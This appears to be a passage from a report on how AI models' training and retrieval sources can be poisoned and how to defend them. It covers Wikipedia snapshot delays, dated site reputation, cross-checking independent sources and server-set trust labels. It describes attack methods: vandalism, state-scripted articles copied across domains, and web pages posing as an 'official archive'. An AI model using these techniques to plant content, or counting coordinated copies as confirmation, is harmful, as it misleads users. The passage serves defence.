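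Carlini and colleagues recommend holding a Wikipedia snapshot for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections. Editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so this would cut the vandalism that gets through to about a fifth.

A site's reputation should have a date too. A developer could start a new record whenever a domain changes owner, and regularly check a random sample of each site's recent claims. If the developer checked 100 claims per site and flagged any site with ten or more errors, the check would flag a site that is still 95% accurate about 3% of the time, and one that has fallen to 85.5% more than 90% of the time.

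Random checks of a domain's pages would work for a large newspaper, but most domains have too few pages, and the checks would miss an attack on a single subject. In a search system, a developer can act on the result quickly by changing a list. A model that learned the old reputation in pretraining will keep applying it until someone retrains it, and the claims it has already learned may survive retraining.

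Checking a claim against other sources helps against every method in the table, including capture. If the archive changes its date and three newspapers from 1932 still have the old one, the disagreement is visible. Carlini and colleagues similarly suggest accepting web content only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control more of them. But the sites have to be independent. The government-scripted articles in Waight and colleagues' study were spread across many domains, and a model with the repetition bias described earlier would probably count each copy as confirmation.

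In a data void, a system has nothing to compare, and the best it can do is tell the user so. In GDI's test, Claude attributed the claim that Volnoye had been captured to Russia's defence ministry. It added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation, so the user could see how little evidence supported the claim. The warning also has to come early. Meta AI mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation of the supposed *Le Point* story.

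Finally, a company that runs a chatbot can prevent users and retrieved pages from supplying trusted labels. Even invented addresses changed answers in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so a web page that could put "official archive" in the label's position might gain undeserved influence. The company's software would set the label and treat any address in a user's message or a search result as ordinary text. Users could then no longer ask for the archive's version directly, unless the company offered a list of sources to choose from. This wouldn't protect an open-weight model, since anyone who runs a copy can put any label in front of the prompt.
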